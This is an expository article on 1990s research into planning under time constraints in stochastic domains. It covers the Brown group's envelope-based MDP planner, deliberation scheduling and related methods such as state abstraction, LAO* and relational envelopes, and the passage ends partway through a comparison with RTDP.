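# Planning under time constraints in stochastic domains: the work of Leslie Kaelbling, Thomas Dean and colleagues, 1993–1998

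## The problem: planning when actions can fail and time is short

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out which actions will take an agent from where it is to a goal. Many early planning programs assumed that every action has its intended effect and that the agent can wait for a complete plan. Neither assumption holds for a mobile robot crossing an office floor. The robot can slip sideways, turn too far or roll past a doorway, and it can end up in a stairwell. It may also have to set off before its computer has found the best route.

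In 1993 four computer scientists at Brown University, Thomas Dean, Leslie Pack Kaelbling, Jak Kirman and Ann Nicholson, began to publish a method for such cases. They worked on "stochastic domains", meaning worlds where the outcome of an action depends partly on chance. *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* presented the planner at the 1993 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A companion paper, at the 1993 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), considered how to divide computing time when the robot plans and moves at the same time. Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues gave the fullest account in *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1995. At UAI 1998, Kaelbling and Dean joined Milos Hauskrecht, Nicolas Meuleau and Craig Boutilier in presenting a different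 approach, which prepares reusable pieces of a plan (macro-actions) in advance.

Kaelbling and Dean had both worked on related problems before 1993. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) argued that a robot that follows a plan without checking its effects is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings. Dean had studied what a planner should do when the time available varies, and half of the 1993 method came from that work.

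### Earlier answers

The oldest method the Brown group considered is the triangle table, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) used in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* to control a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Their planner, STRIPS, produces a fixed list of actions. The table lists the facts each action needs to work, and shows which of them earlier actions supply and which have to hold from the start. For any step, the table also gives a set of facts, called a kernel, that is enough for the rest of the plan to succeed from there.

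A second program, PLANEX, carries out the plan. After each action it checks the kernels in reverse order, beginning with the goal, and the first one that holds determines what the robot does next. If the plan is to push a box under a window and climb on it, and another box turns out to be there already, a late kernel holds and PLANEX skips the pushing. If a push fails, an earlier kernel holds and PLANEX repeats the step. If the robot ends up somewhere that matches no kernel, STRIPS has to plan again. Dean and his co-authors saw this as the weakness, because the table covers the expected path but not the places an error is likely to take the robot.

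One way to handle failures is to detect them and make a new plan, as systems such as David Wilkins's SIPE did. Fikes and colleagues had considered replanning after every step but rejected it because it required too much computation. Even replanning only after failures means computing a new plan when the robot is already off course and time is short. Dean and colleagues judged this often too slow for time-critical work.

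The opposite approach is to do all the planning beforehand. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that takes a goal but no fixed starting point, and prepares a reaction for each possible situation. Execution is then fast, since the robot only has to recognise its situation and look up the response, but the size of the plan is a problem.

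In 1989 Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* quantified that problem. With n independent yes/no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, and far more possible universal plans than small electronic circuits to encode them. The average universal plan therefore needs on the order of 2ⁿ logic gates, which for thirty sensors is about a billion. This is an argument about averages, and a particular plan may well be compact because real problems have structure. Schoppers's defence rested largely on that fact. Ginsberg also explicitly declined to argue against planning for every reasonably likely contingency, or even for the vaguely likely ones, which is the kind of planning the Brown planner does.

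The 1993 and 1995 papers also criticize all these methods for planning as though the world were deterministic, then adding monitoring or ready-made reactions because it isn't. None of the methods uses the probability that an action will fail when choosing which action to take.

### Answers that improve with time

The first of the two ideas the group combined comes from *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988). Its example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but even a correct answer is worthless once the object has gone. A program that always takes ten seconds is therefore a poor choice if the robot sometimes has six seconds and sometimes thirty.

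Dean and Boddy called the alternative an anytime algorithm. It can be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead and gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve in a regular way as it runs. (In the later papers, the answers need only improve on average.) When several objects are on the way and there is one processor, deliberation scheduling decides which object gets the next slice of computing time. If extra computing time brings diminishing returns for every decision, the scheduler can fill in its timetable backwards from the last deadline, one small slice at a time. Each slice goes to the object that would gain most from it, given the time that object already has, and only objects whose deadlines fall after the slice are eligible. The last stretch of time can only help the objects that leave the belt last, so filling it first leaves more of the earlier time for the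 urgent ones. With small enough slices, the timetable comes as close to the best possible as one likes.

For that result, Dean and Boddy assumed that reactions are instantaneous and independent of one another, and they warned that dropping the first assumption can make the problem arbitrarily complex. Neither assumption holds for a robot crossing a building, because its movements take time and each one changes which choices come next.

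Drummond and Bresina's *Anytime Synthetic Projection* (1990) presented a method for planning sequences of actions that directly inspired the Brown work. As Dean and colleagues describe it, a routine called "traverse" searches for a chain of actions that reaches the goal if each action has its most likely result. It then turns the chain into rules that specify what to do in each situation. A second routine, "robustify", finds a likely departure from the chain and calls "traverse" again to plan a recovery. It repeats this for as long as time allows, so the plan is fragile at first and covers more accidents the longer the method runs.

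Drummond and Bresina aimed to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, while the Brown group wanted to reach it in the fewest steps on average. A plan can easily meet the first aim without meeting the second. On a connected floor with no traps, a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach its destination with probability one, so by the first measure it does as well as a robot that drives straight there. Dean and colleagues also objected that the older method cannot use expected values to recognise and avoid whole dangerous regions. This objection is strongest for regions that are slow to leave, because a region with no way out, such as a closed stairwell, also lowers the probability of success and so scores badly on both measures.

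The older aim is now a standard objective in the field, known as MaxProb, and the international competition for probabilistic planners bases its scoring partly on it, as Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) report. They also cite proposals to combine the two aims by choosing the lowest-cost policy among those most likely to succeed.

### Markov decision processes

To reason about average speed, the group needed a model with probabilities, so they borrowed the Markov decision process (MDP) from operations research. An MDP has a finite set of states S, a set of actions A, and a probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R gives the numerical reward for being in each state.

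In the 1993 experiments, the world was one floor of an office building, divided into 166 locations. The robot could face four directions in each location, which made 664 states. It had five actions: stay, go forward, turn left, turn right and turn about. Staying always succeeded. The other actions succeeded with probability 0.8 in most places, and the remaining 0.2 was spread over slips, overshoots and excess rotation. The robot always knew which state it was in.

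A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. It is the same kind of object as a universal plan, but the MDP supplies a way to say how good it is. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; near 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present. One can write the value as a single step plus whatever follows:

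V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ Pr(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′. A policy is optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

### Turning goals into rewards

To express a goal p, such as being in the printer room, Dean and colleagues set the reward to 0 in every state where p holds and −1 everywhere else. They also make the goal states absorbing, meaning that every action taken in one leaves the robot there. Since each step outside the goal states earns −1, the value of a state with γ close to 1 is roughly minus the expected number of steps to the goal. Because the goal states are absorbing, the robot heads for the nearest place where p is true, regardless of what might happen to it afterwards.

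The same calculation applies to danger. A robot stuck in the stairwell receives −1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − γ). In one 1993 run, γ was 0.999999, so the stairwell had a value of −1,000,000. A detour of about a hundred steps was therefore worth taking to remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance of falling in.

Logicians had richer ways to state goals, such as "eventually p" and "always p". In the 1995 paper Dean and colleagues explain why these make poor instructions for an agent. An agent told to achieve p eventually can put it off indefinitely without ever disobeying, and no agent in a real world can keep p true for ever. They offer three replacements, all with the 0 and −1 rewards:

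- **As soon as possible.** The states where p holds are absorbing. This is the goal just described.
- **As long as possible.** The states where p is false are absorbing. The robot pays nothing until p fails and then pays for ever, so the optimal policy delays the failure. This depends on discounting: with γ just below 1, each extra step of delay saves about one unit.
- **As much as possible.** No state is made absorbing, and the robot tries to spend as much of its time as it can where p holds.

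One can also combine goals. If the goal is to achieve p as soon as possible while keeping q true until then, the states where q is false, such as the stairwell, also become absorbing. For "p or q, whichever comes first", the reward in each state is the larger of the two rewards, and for "p and q together" it is the smaller.

Their method for preferring goal p to goal q does not work as printed. It multiplies each goal's reward by a weight and takes the larger result, but the reward for satisfying a goal is zero, and weighting leaves it at zero. A state that satisfies only q therefore scores the same as one that satisfies p. To rank below p, q would need a small permanent penalty.

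### Policy iteration and its cost

Given the model and the rewards, there are standard procedures that find the optimal policy. The Brown group used policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Work out its value in every state. The value equation holds once for each state, which gives |S| linear equations in |S| unknowns (|S| is the number of states). Solve them.
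3. In each state, look for an action that would do better if the robot took it once and then went back to the current policy, that is, an action a for which R(s) + γ Σ Pr(s, a, s′) V(s′) is greater than V(s). If there is one, switch to it.
4. If any action changed, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose for simplicity that a robot is one move from its goal and that a failed "go" leaves it where it was. The initial policy is "stay", which has a value of −1,000,000 with γ at 0.999999, since the robot never arrives. Trying "go" once before returning to "stay" gives −1 plus a one-in-five chance of −1,000,000, or about −200,001, so the policy changes to "go". Solving the equation again gives −1.25, because at 0.8 per attempt the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average. Staying for one step first would now give −2.25, so the policy doesn't change and the procedure stops.

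Every round produces a strictly better policy, and there are only finitely many policies, so the procedure must end at an optimal one. Dean and colleagues preferred it to Richard Bellman's value iteration for this reason and because a definite end made their experiments easier to debug. It also ends quickly in practice, never taking more than 16 rounds on a version of the robot world with 6,000 states.

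The heavy computation is within each round, where solving |S| equations can take up to about |S|³ operations. That is some 290 million for the 664-state floor and about 740 times as many for 6,000 states. Real cases take less computation because a robot can reach only a few states in one move (15.6 on average here), so most of the probabilities in the equations are zero. But the number of states still doubles with each yes/no fact added to the model. If five doors on the floor can each be open or shut, the 664 states become 21,248, and the cubic bound rises by a factor of more than 32,000.

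The number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe the world, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the number of facts. Much of that time goes into corridors that a robot with a known start and destination will hardly ever enter. The 1993 planner saves time by leaving most of them out at first and planning within a small set of states, called the envelope.

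## The 1993 planner: solving a small part of the problem first

The first envelope contains one route from the robot's position to its goal. The planner then adds the places where the robot is most likely to end up by accident, and keeps adding places until time runs out. Drummond and Bresina's method also improved a first route in this way. But the Brown planner solves the problem again for the whole envelope each time the envelope grows, so adding a place can change the route itself as well as provide a way to recover from an error.

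### The envelope and the state OUT

To treat the envelope, E, as a complete MDP, the planner needs to know what happens when an action takes the robot outside. It therefore adds one artificial state, OUT, which stands for every state not in the envelope, and gives it all the missing probability:

Pr(s, a, OUT) = 1 − Σ Pr(s, a, s′)

The sum is over the states s′ in E. Transitions inside the envelope keep their original probabilities. OUT is absorbing, and the designer chooses its fixed value, V(OUT). If the robot can call the planner again after leaving the envelope, Dean and colleagues suggest setting V(OUT) to the estimated value of the state it reaches, minus a penalty for the time spent replanning.

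Suppose that "go" keeps the robot on its route nine times in ten and otherwise sends it into a side corridor outside the envelope. With V(OUT) at −4000, the risk of that slip adds about 400 steps to the number the planner expects the robot to need. If the planner then adds the side corridor to the envelope and finds a reliable way back that takes two extra steps, the risk adds about 0.2 steps.

If the robot leaves the envelope, it follows reflexes, which are default actions such as standing still. The computed policy and the reflexes together give an action for every state.

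### The algorithm

1. Search for a path from the start to the goal. The search is depth-first, which means that it follows one chain of actions as far as it can before backing up to try another. It considers the most probable outcome of each action, and tries the likeliest of these first.
2. Make the states on that path the first envelope.
3. Send every transition that leaves the envelope to OUT, and find the best policy for the resulting small MDP by policy iteration.
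4. Find the fringe, which is the set of outside states that the current policy can reach in one step. Simulate the policy to work out how likely the robot is to fall into each of them, and add the N likeliest to the envelope.
5. Go back to step 3. Stop at the deadline, or when the envelope contains every state, in which case the policy is optimal for the whole problem.

Step 3 usually takes little computation, because policy iteration can start from the previous round's policy. Adding a few states seldom changes the policy much, so two or three iterations are usually enough. Occasionally a new state reveals a serious danger or a much better path, and the whole policy changes.

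In the 1995 version, Dean and colleagues improved the first path by cutting out detours and adding states that offer a second way along a weak stretch. The program does this for several paths and keeps the shortest. They also considered other ways to extend the envelope. Adding the whole fringe is simple but brings in many states that the robot will hardly ever reach. Adding a chain of states from each likely fringe state back to the envelope is closer to what Drummond and Bresina did. In the 1993 experiments, the planner added only the fringe states themselves.

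The 1995 paper lists three informal assumptions about the world. Workable solutions must be common, or the search for a first path could use up all the available time. Each state should have few possible successors, which keeps the fringe small. Nearby states should have similar values, so that the planner can reasonably estimate the value of states it hasn't examined. The planner also requires the probability of every outcome, and it handles movement errors but not sensing errors.

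### The stairwell

The assumption about similar values fails at a stairwell in the Brown building. A robot in the corridor may be forty steps from its goal, while the stairwell beside the corridor has a value of −1,000,000.

Dean and colleagues used it to show how the policy changes as the envelope grows, with V(OUT) set to −4000. The robot can fall into the stairwell only from the north, because there are walls on the other three sides. At first the stairwell is outside the envelope, and the policy sends the robot along the shortest path past it. When the stairwell enters the envelope, the policy steers the robot further north around it. Once all the surrounding locations are also in the envelope, the policy sends the robot along a longer route where the walls protect it.

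For example, suppose the short route carries a 0.001 chance of slipping into the stairwell. While the stairwell is part of OUT, that risk adds about 0.001 × 4000 = 4 expected steps, so a safe detour of twenty steps isn't worth taking. Once the stairwell is in the envelope, the same risk adds about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected steps, so the detour is clearly better.

The value of OUT also lets the planner look for alternatives. If the only known route had a one per cent chance of ending in the stairwell, the risk would count as about 10,000 steps. The best policy for the small problem would then be to leave the envelope on purpose, which would count as 4,000. The states just outside would become likely fringe states, so the planner would add them and might find a safe way round.

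### Why a larger envelope can give a worse policy

Until the envelope includes the whole world, the planner can't guarantee that each round will produce a better policy than the last. Policy iteration finds the best policy for the small MDP, which is wrong about everything outside the envelope.

In an invented case, a robot can take one of two routes. Route A has 30 steps and a 0.01 chance of a slip into a harmless corridor, from which the robot would need about 50 steps to recover. Route B has 50 steps and a 0.001 chance of a fall into a stairwell. Neither the corridor nor the stairwell is in the envelope. At first the envelope contains only route A. When the planner adds route B's states, it estimates A at 30 + 40 = 70 steps and B at 50 + 4 = 54, so it switches to B. The true figures are about 30.5 steps for A and 1,050 for B.

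A later round can correct the mistake by adding the stairwell. But the planner ranks fringe states by how likely the robot is to reach them, not by how harmful they would be, so it may add many common, trivial accidents before it adds a rare disaster.

The group hoped for improvement in expectation. Their 1993 companion paper, *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, defines this as an average over starting points and goals drawn from some fixed distribution. The group acknowledged that even this average fails to rise in some worlds that one can construct. They believed that it does rise in most fairly benign navigation problems, and in 1995 they explicitly excluded mazes. Their evidence was experimental, since they had no proof that the planner's estimates of its policies' values track the true values.

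### Dividing the time before a deadline

The simplest use of the planner is precursor deliberation, in which all planning ends before the robot moves. If the robot must start at a fixed time, the planner has to divide the time until then between extending the envelope and computing a policy.

If the choice of new states doesn't depend on the current policy, a single round is enough. The planner extends the envelope once and then solves it:

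time for extension + time for solving = total time

Each second spent on extension leaves less time for solving and makes the problem larger. To find the best way to divide time between the two, the scheduler needs three statistics from earlier runs: the average improvement for a given amount of extension time, the average size of the resulting envelope, and the average time it takes to solve an envelope of that size.

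In practice the choice of states depends on the policy, because the fringe is made up of the places where the current policy might send the robot. The planner therefore alternates between extension and solving over several rounds, and the scheduler must choose how many rounds to run and how long to spend on each part of each round. Dean and colleagues suspected that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, which means roughly that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

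They used a greedy rule instead. Before each round, the program looks up the expected gain from adding different numbers of states, and the expected time to add them and solve the new problem. It picks the number with the highest expected gain per unit of time. The figures below are an invented example for an envelope that already has 50 states.

| States added | Expected gain (steps saved) | Expected time (seconds) | Gain per second |
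|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 20 | 24 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 40 | 30 | 2.5 | 12 |

The planner adds 10 states, then applies the rule again using the statistics for an envelope of 60. The rule accounts for only one round at a time, so it can miss a larger total saving. If one second remains and a second batch of 10 would save only 7 more steps, the greedy rule saves 22 steps in total, while a single batch of 20 would have saved 24.

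The robot uses the policy from the previous round if the deadline comes during extension, and the policy from the last completed iteration if it comes during policy iteration. The same statistics also apply to a robot with no deadline but a fixed penalty for each moment of delay. Dean and colleagues set aside the harder case in which the signal to start can come at any time.

They also found that the size of the envelope was not enough to predict the gain, so they added the estimated value of the current policy to the lookup table. An envelope of 100 states with a poor policy has more room for improvement than one of the same size with a good policy.

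### The test on 620 runs

For the AAAI paper, Dean and colleagues generated 1.6 million data points on the 664-state floor to fill in the statistics. They then ran the planner 620 times on the same floor with random starts and goals, and compared it with policy iteration on all 664 states. To average over easy and hard problems, they measured time as a fraction of what policy iteration needed to reach the optimal policy. They measured quality as the value of the optimal policy divided by the value of the current one. Values are negative, so this ratio is near 0 for a very bad policy and 1 for an optimal one. (The 1993 text has the fraction upside down, and the 1995 paper corrects it.)

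The planner found a good policy early and typically came close to the optimum before policy iteration had finished. Two simpler rules, adding a small fixed number of states each time and adding the whole fringe, did fairly well, though not as well as the greedy rule. The group said it needed more experiments before it could draw firm conclusions about which rule to use where.

This is good evidence that a small envelope suffices on that floor, but the comparison favours the planner in two ways. It doesn't count the time taken to collect 1.6 million data points, which a robot in a new building might have to collect again. Policy iteration also produces more, because it gives the best action from every starting point. A robot that makes many trips to the same place could compute that policy once and reuse it.

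Dean and colleagues wrote that the method suits relatively benign worlds with several paths to the goal and should struggle in others. If there is only one path, all the benefit comes from the initial search. Adding a state improves the policy only if the robot can recover from that state, so a larger envelope may help little in a world full of traps.

### Ignoring states or grouping them

Richard Dearden and Craig Boutilier, at the University of British Columbia, objected to leaving out any states at all. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning* (1997), they pointed out that states outside an envelope influence the policy only through a guess at the value of OUT. They saw no clear way to make that guess to a desired accuracy, and without one it is hard to say how far the policy might be from the best.

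Their alternative keeps every state but treats similar ones as the same. The program picks the facts that matter most to the reward, adds any facts that affect whether an action can change them, and repeats until there are none left to add. It then ignores all other facts. States that agree on the remaining facts form a group, and all states in a group have the same probability of moving to a given other group. The groups therefore form a valid, smaller MDP.

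Their example is a robot that fetches coffee from a shop across the street. Six yes/no facts define 64 states: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has coffee, whether the user has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella and whether it is wet. The reward is 0.8 if the user has coffee and 0.2 if the robot is dry. If the program starts from whether the user has coffee, it keeps only the first three facts, which leaves 8 groups of states. Solving this smaller problem took 2% as long as solving the full one, and the resulting policy was suboptimal in one of the 64 states, where the robot should have taken the umbrella before going out in the rain. This was partly luck, because the small problem makes all actions equally good once the user has coffee, and the program happened to choose one that keeps the robot indoors.

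The method also guarantees that if rewards within a group differ by at most δ, the loss from using the simplified policy is at most γδ/(1 − γ). For the coffee robot, δ is 0.2 and γ is 0.95, so the loss is at most 3.8, while the optimal values range from about 12 to 20. This limit is absolute, so the loss can still be a large share of the optimal value. If no coffee were available, staying dry would be the only reward left, and the simplified policy would ignore it.

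Dearden and Boutilier tested a larger version with 2,048 states, where policy iteration took 1,588 seconds and optimal values ran from 22.4 to 42.0.

| Groups | Time (seconds) | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.34 | 8.26 | 19.6 |
| 64 | 1.03 | 3.27 | 7.39 |
| 256 | 9.74 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

The results were weaker on a manufacturing problem that they had not designed with grouping in mind. The only available simplification cut the number of states from 512 to 32 and took about 1% of the time, but it lost an average of 5.99 in value, where values ranged from 0 to 20.

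The criticism of OUT is right, as the two-route example shows. But grouping wouldn't have helped on the Brown floor, where the program could not ignore the robot's location because it determines both the reward and the effect of every move. Envelopes suit problems in which most states are far from any sensible route, and grouping suits problems with many minor facts. Dearden and Boutilier say that the approaches complement each other. For example, a policy for the groups could supply the reflexes outside an envelope, and the values of the groups could replace the single number for OUT. Dean and his co-authors were also moving towards abstraction, and in 1995 they outlined a version of their planner that would start with a few important facts and add others if time allowed. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) later surveyed planning under uncertainty, concentrating on ways to simplify large problems.

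### Choosing where to search

In *Control Strategies for a Stochastic Planner*, Tash and Russell (1994) kept the idea of a growing set of states but changed how the planner chooses what to add. Their algorithm records how much computation it has spent on each part of its model and uses this record to decide where more work is worthwhile. The agent can also save computation by staying in parts of the world it has already planned for. They argued that this directs effort better than earlier methods. The Brown planner keeps no such record and decides how many states to add using average gains from past runs.

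A closer relative is LAO*, which Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced in 1998 and described in full in *LAO* (2001). It also solves a partial problem, adds states that the current best policy can reach, and solves again. The original version even used policy iteration for the solving step, as Röger and Keller (2018) note in *Planning and Optimization*. But instead of using OUT, LAO* gives each unexplored state its own estimate from a heuristic, a quick rule such as the straight-line distance to the goal. If the heuristic never overestimates the cost, and the algorithm runs until its best policy can reach no unexplored state, that policy is optimal from the start state, and LAO* can find it without examining every state.

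In the two-route example, LAO* could not finish with route B while the stairwell was still an unexplored state within reach. It would have to examine the stairwell first, and would then find the cost. The Brown planner, however, has the advantage of starting with a complete path to the goal. If LAO* has to stop early, its optimistic estimates may lead the robot towards places from which it has no plan. Solving again after each expansion also takes a lot of computation, which *Iterative Bounding LAO* (2010) names as the algorithm's main drawback.

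### Envelopes for worlds with many objects

Kaelbling returned to envelopes after moving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and Natalia Gardiol applied them to worlds with many objects, where even listing the states is impractical. *Envelope-based Planning in Relational MDPs* (2003) describes the world with relational rules, which refer to objects by their properties and relations, so a single rule for moving one block onto another covers every pair of blocks.

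Their test problem was to stack all the blocks on a table. A move succeeds with probability 0.7. Otherwise the block falls and the gripper breaks, and the robot has to repair the gripper before doing anything else. With two blocks, the first plan is a single move. The state with the broken gripper is in the fringe, and once the program adds it to the envelope, the policy includes a repair.

With more blocks, finding the first plan becomes the hard part because there are so many possible moves, many of which differ only in which block they involve. In one arrangement of five blocks, 12 possible moves have only three kinds of effect, so the program tries one of each kind. Grouping moves this way cut the search for a first plan from a couple of hours to a couple of minutes.

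Gardiol and Kaelbling compared the envelope method with policy iteration on problems with five blocks (768 states) and six blocks (5,228 states). The envelope method found good policies much sooner, although policy iteration eventually caught up. Policy iteration could not handle seven blocks (more than 37,000 states), while the envelope method could plan for more than twelve. The first plan mattered a great deal, since an envelope that began with only the start state produced worse policies for the same number of states. The shortcut for similar moves had a limit, because a program that ignored colour might try the wrong block when the goal required a green one on top.

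Five years later they combined envelopes with grouping. The program in *Adaptive Envelope MDPs for Relational Equivalence-based Planning* (2008) starts with only the facts it needs for a rough plan, so each state in the envelope stands for a group of real states. It can then extend the envelope, as the 1993 planner did, or add a fact to the description. In one test, the robot picks up most blocks with probability 0.9 but green ones with probability 0.6. If the description leaves out colour, the program can only place the probability between 0.6 and 0.9. It looks for the widest such interval and adds the missing fact. It keeps up to five descriptions at once and uses the policy with the highest estimated value.

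With 50 blocks, this problem has about 3 × 10⁷⁹ states. The program handled it in about 400 seconds with an envelope of around 25 grouped states. A version with no grouping ran out of memory beyond 10 blocks. But adding colour made little difference to the average reward per step, which was 0.111, against 0.110 for a version that never extended its description.

The extra facts mattered more in a second test, where the robot could move a block either in one unreliable step or in two steps that were more reliable. The simplest description left out whether the gripper was holding a block, which ruled out the two-step method. With 20 blocks, the program that could add this fact earned 0.143 per step, and the fixed version earned 0.114. It also took twice as long, about 560 seconds against 280. In a military logistics game, the two versions scored about the same on the smaller problems, but only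 the program that could add facts finished the largest, which had 10²⁰ states. In all these tests, as in the 620 runs at Brown, the program finished planning before the agent began to act.

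## 1993–1995: planning while acting

The Brown group also studied recurrent deliberation, in which planning continues while the robot moves. The computer is free again once the robot has set off, and the policy may still be poor. Continuing to plan lets the robot leave sooner, with a rough policy. The planner can also use the robot's actual position to rule out accidents that didn't happen.

### Two programs in parallel

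Dean and colleagues divided the agent into a deliberation module, which computes policies, and an execution module, which carries them out. The two run at the same time and exchange only the latest policy and the robot's current state. In the simplest version, they do this every n ticks of a clock, where each tick is one move of the robot. At tick n, the deliberation module hands over the policy it has just finished, receives the current state and starts on the policy it will deliver at tick 2n.

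Every policy is therefore based on a position that is n moves old. If n is 10 and the robot is in the lobby when planning starts, the planner has to prepare for wherever the robot will be ten moves later. It can estimate that position by simulating the current policy from the lobby. A slip may still take the robot outside the new envelope, where it has only its reflexes to follow. If they make it stand still, it waits there for ten moves until the next policy arrives.

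### Which states to forget

The recurrent planner removes states from the envelope as well as adding them, because an envelope that only grew would soon contain everywhere the robot had been and take too long to solve. The obvious states to remove are those in the corridor behind the robot, if it is unlikely to go back.

The planner should not remove states from the envelope just because the robot is unlikely to reach them. A robot rarely falls into the stairwell because the policy steers around it, and the policy does so only because the stairwell is in the envelope. If the planner removes the stairwell, it becomes part of OUT again, and the short route beside it looks attractive again.

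Dean and colleagues wanted to keep dangers that lie between the robot and its goal and drop places the robot has already passed. Among states with a lower value than the robot's current state, their rule removes the N that the robot is least likely to reach. This works for a corridor behind the robot, which has a lower value because it is further from the goal. But a stairwell ahead also has a much lower value, and a good policy makes the robot very unlikely to enter it, so it is among the first candidates for removal. The group's tests of the strategy table, described below, could not show how much this matters for inescapable traps, because the simulated worlds no longer contained any.

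### What more thinking is worth

At each point the planner could extend the envelope, prune it or improve the policy, in any order and by any amount. The group kept this choice manageable by writing a small set of strategies, each a fixed sequence of these operations. One strategy might first find a path if the robot has left the envelope, then add the 50 most likely fringe states, and then run policy iteration.

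Suppose the robot is in state s and follows policy π, and a strategy would take k steps to produce a new policy. Its estimated gain is

−(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏ E[V_new(s′)] − V_π(s)

The first term is the cost of the k steps that the robot takes in the meantime. In the second, s′ is the robot's state after those steps, which it takes under the old policy, and E is the average over the possible values of s′. The last term subtracts the value of keeping the old policy permanently. The formula assumes that the robot can't reach the goal within the k steps, though the group said it was easy to extend.

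When γ is very close to 1, a strategy's gain can be measured by counting steps. Suppose the robot needs 80 more steps under the old policy. If a strategy takes 10 steps to run, and the new policy will need 60 from where the robot will then be, the strategy saves 80 − 10 − 60 = 10 steps. A more thorough strategy might take 40 steps to run and leave 35 to go, which saves only 5. It may produce a better policy, but the robot has to follow the old one for 40 steps first.

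The group had first written a more far-sighted formula, in which the robot follows the old policy for n steps, the new one for n steps and the optimal policy after that. This formula requires the value of the optimal policy, which the planner has no time to compute. The simpler formula avoids this by assuming that the planner will run one more strategy and then stop permanently.

That assumption raised the problem of how to value a policy that the planner will soon replace, which Dean and colleagues left unsolved in both 1993 and 1995. If the valuation assumes that the reflexes keep the robot standing still outside the envelope and that nothing ever rescues it, leaving the envelope counts as being as bad as falling into the stairwell, even though the planner would in fact send a new policy shortly afterwards.

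As a stopgap, the group gave OUT a small probability of leading back into the envelope. A probability of 0.02 per step, for example, would make each fall out of the envelope last about 50 steps on average. The right probability depends on how quickly the planner usually recovers from a fall, which depends on the strategies it chooses. But it chooses strategies by their estimated gains, which depend on that same probability. The group noted that solving a large set of simultaneous equations might resolve this circularity, but they chose a value by hand and found that it worked reasonably well.

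### The 1993 test

For their UAI paper, Dean and colleagues wrote 24 strategies, which added or removed 10, 20, 50 or 100 states at a time. They ran about 4,000 simulated journeys in which the planner picked strategies at random, and collected 100,000 measurements of the gain. From these they built a table of each strategy's average gain per step of computing time, broken down by the size of the envelope, the estimated value of the current state, the ratio of the envelope's size to the fringe's, and the distance from start to goal in grid squares. During a journey, the planner looks up its situation in the table and runs the strategy with the highest entry.

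The test world had 1,422 locations and 5,688 states, four per location. The group chose 25 pairs of starts and goals, with each start less than a third of the world's diameter from its goal, and compared the table with two ways of using policy iteration on the whole world.

| Method | Average steps to goal |
|---|---|
| Strategy table | 71 |
| Policy iteration, sending the robot each intermediate policy | 87 |
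| Policy iteration, sending only the finished policy | 246 |

The group described the improvement from 87 steps to 71 as small but statistically significant. They also admitted that the program still had bugs when they ran the test, and they expected better results because its estimates had been too pessimistic. Sending the robot unfinished policies accounts for 159 of the 175 steps saved between 246 and 71, so little of the difference came from envelopes. The short journeys probably helped the envelope method too, because policy iteration had to solve the whole world even when the goal was near.

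### Larger worlds

In 1995 Dean and colleagues reported how the comparison changes with the size of the world, which they enlarged by joining copies of the office floor in a grid. According to the project's final report to its military sponsors, *Distributed Planning and Control for Applications in Transportation Scheduling* (Dean 1998), the worlds ranged from 632 to 15,800 states, and the team used 12 strategies and 50 pairs of starts and goals and took 600,000 measurements.

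The strategy table was no better than either use of policy iteration in the smaller worlds, but it had a marked advantage in the larger ones. With the table, the time to reach the goal grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, whereas it grew faster with policy iteration. Waiting for a finished policy became infeasible in the larger worlds. These results fit the reason for using an envelope, because solving the whole problem on a single floor takes so little computation that an envelope can't reduce it by much.

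Measurements from small worlds also worked fairly well in large ones, which would save a lot of preparation. This is an easy case of transfer, though, because the large worlds were copies of the small one.

The program could miss a shortcut because it never looked for another route to the goal after finding the first, a weakness the group attributed to a missing component. The robot did well if the first path was close to the shortest possible, but if that path was poor, the planner explored most of the world and lost its advantage over policy iteration.

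### Three rivals on 500 worlds

The broadest test compared the envelope method with three other planners. Dean and colleagues varied the size of the world (four levels), the number of actions the robot took per second of computing time, or "volatility" (five levels), the chance that an action failed (five) and the share of states that were traps (five). The combinations gave 500 worlds, all variants of the same simulated floor plan. The traps were hard but not impossible to leave.

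The envelope planner in this test always used the same strategy: search for a path, prune, add fringe states, then run policy iteration. It had no table of statistics, because gathering them for all 500 worlds would have taken several years of computer time. The results are therefore evidence about envelopes but not about deliberation scheduling. The path search now scored each path by its probability of success divided by its length, which the group found much more effective than depth-first search.

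The first rival was real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), by Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, which is far too optimistic, and simulates journeys from the robot's present position. At each step it takes the action that looks best and recalculates the current state's value from those of its possible successors. Visited states soon look worse than unvisited ones, so the simulation spreads out until it finds the goal. The real robot follows the latest values as they improve. Barto and his colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the values converge to the optimal ones for every state relevant to getting from start to goal.

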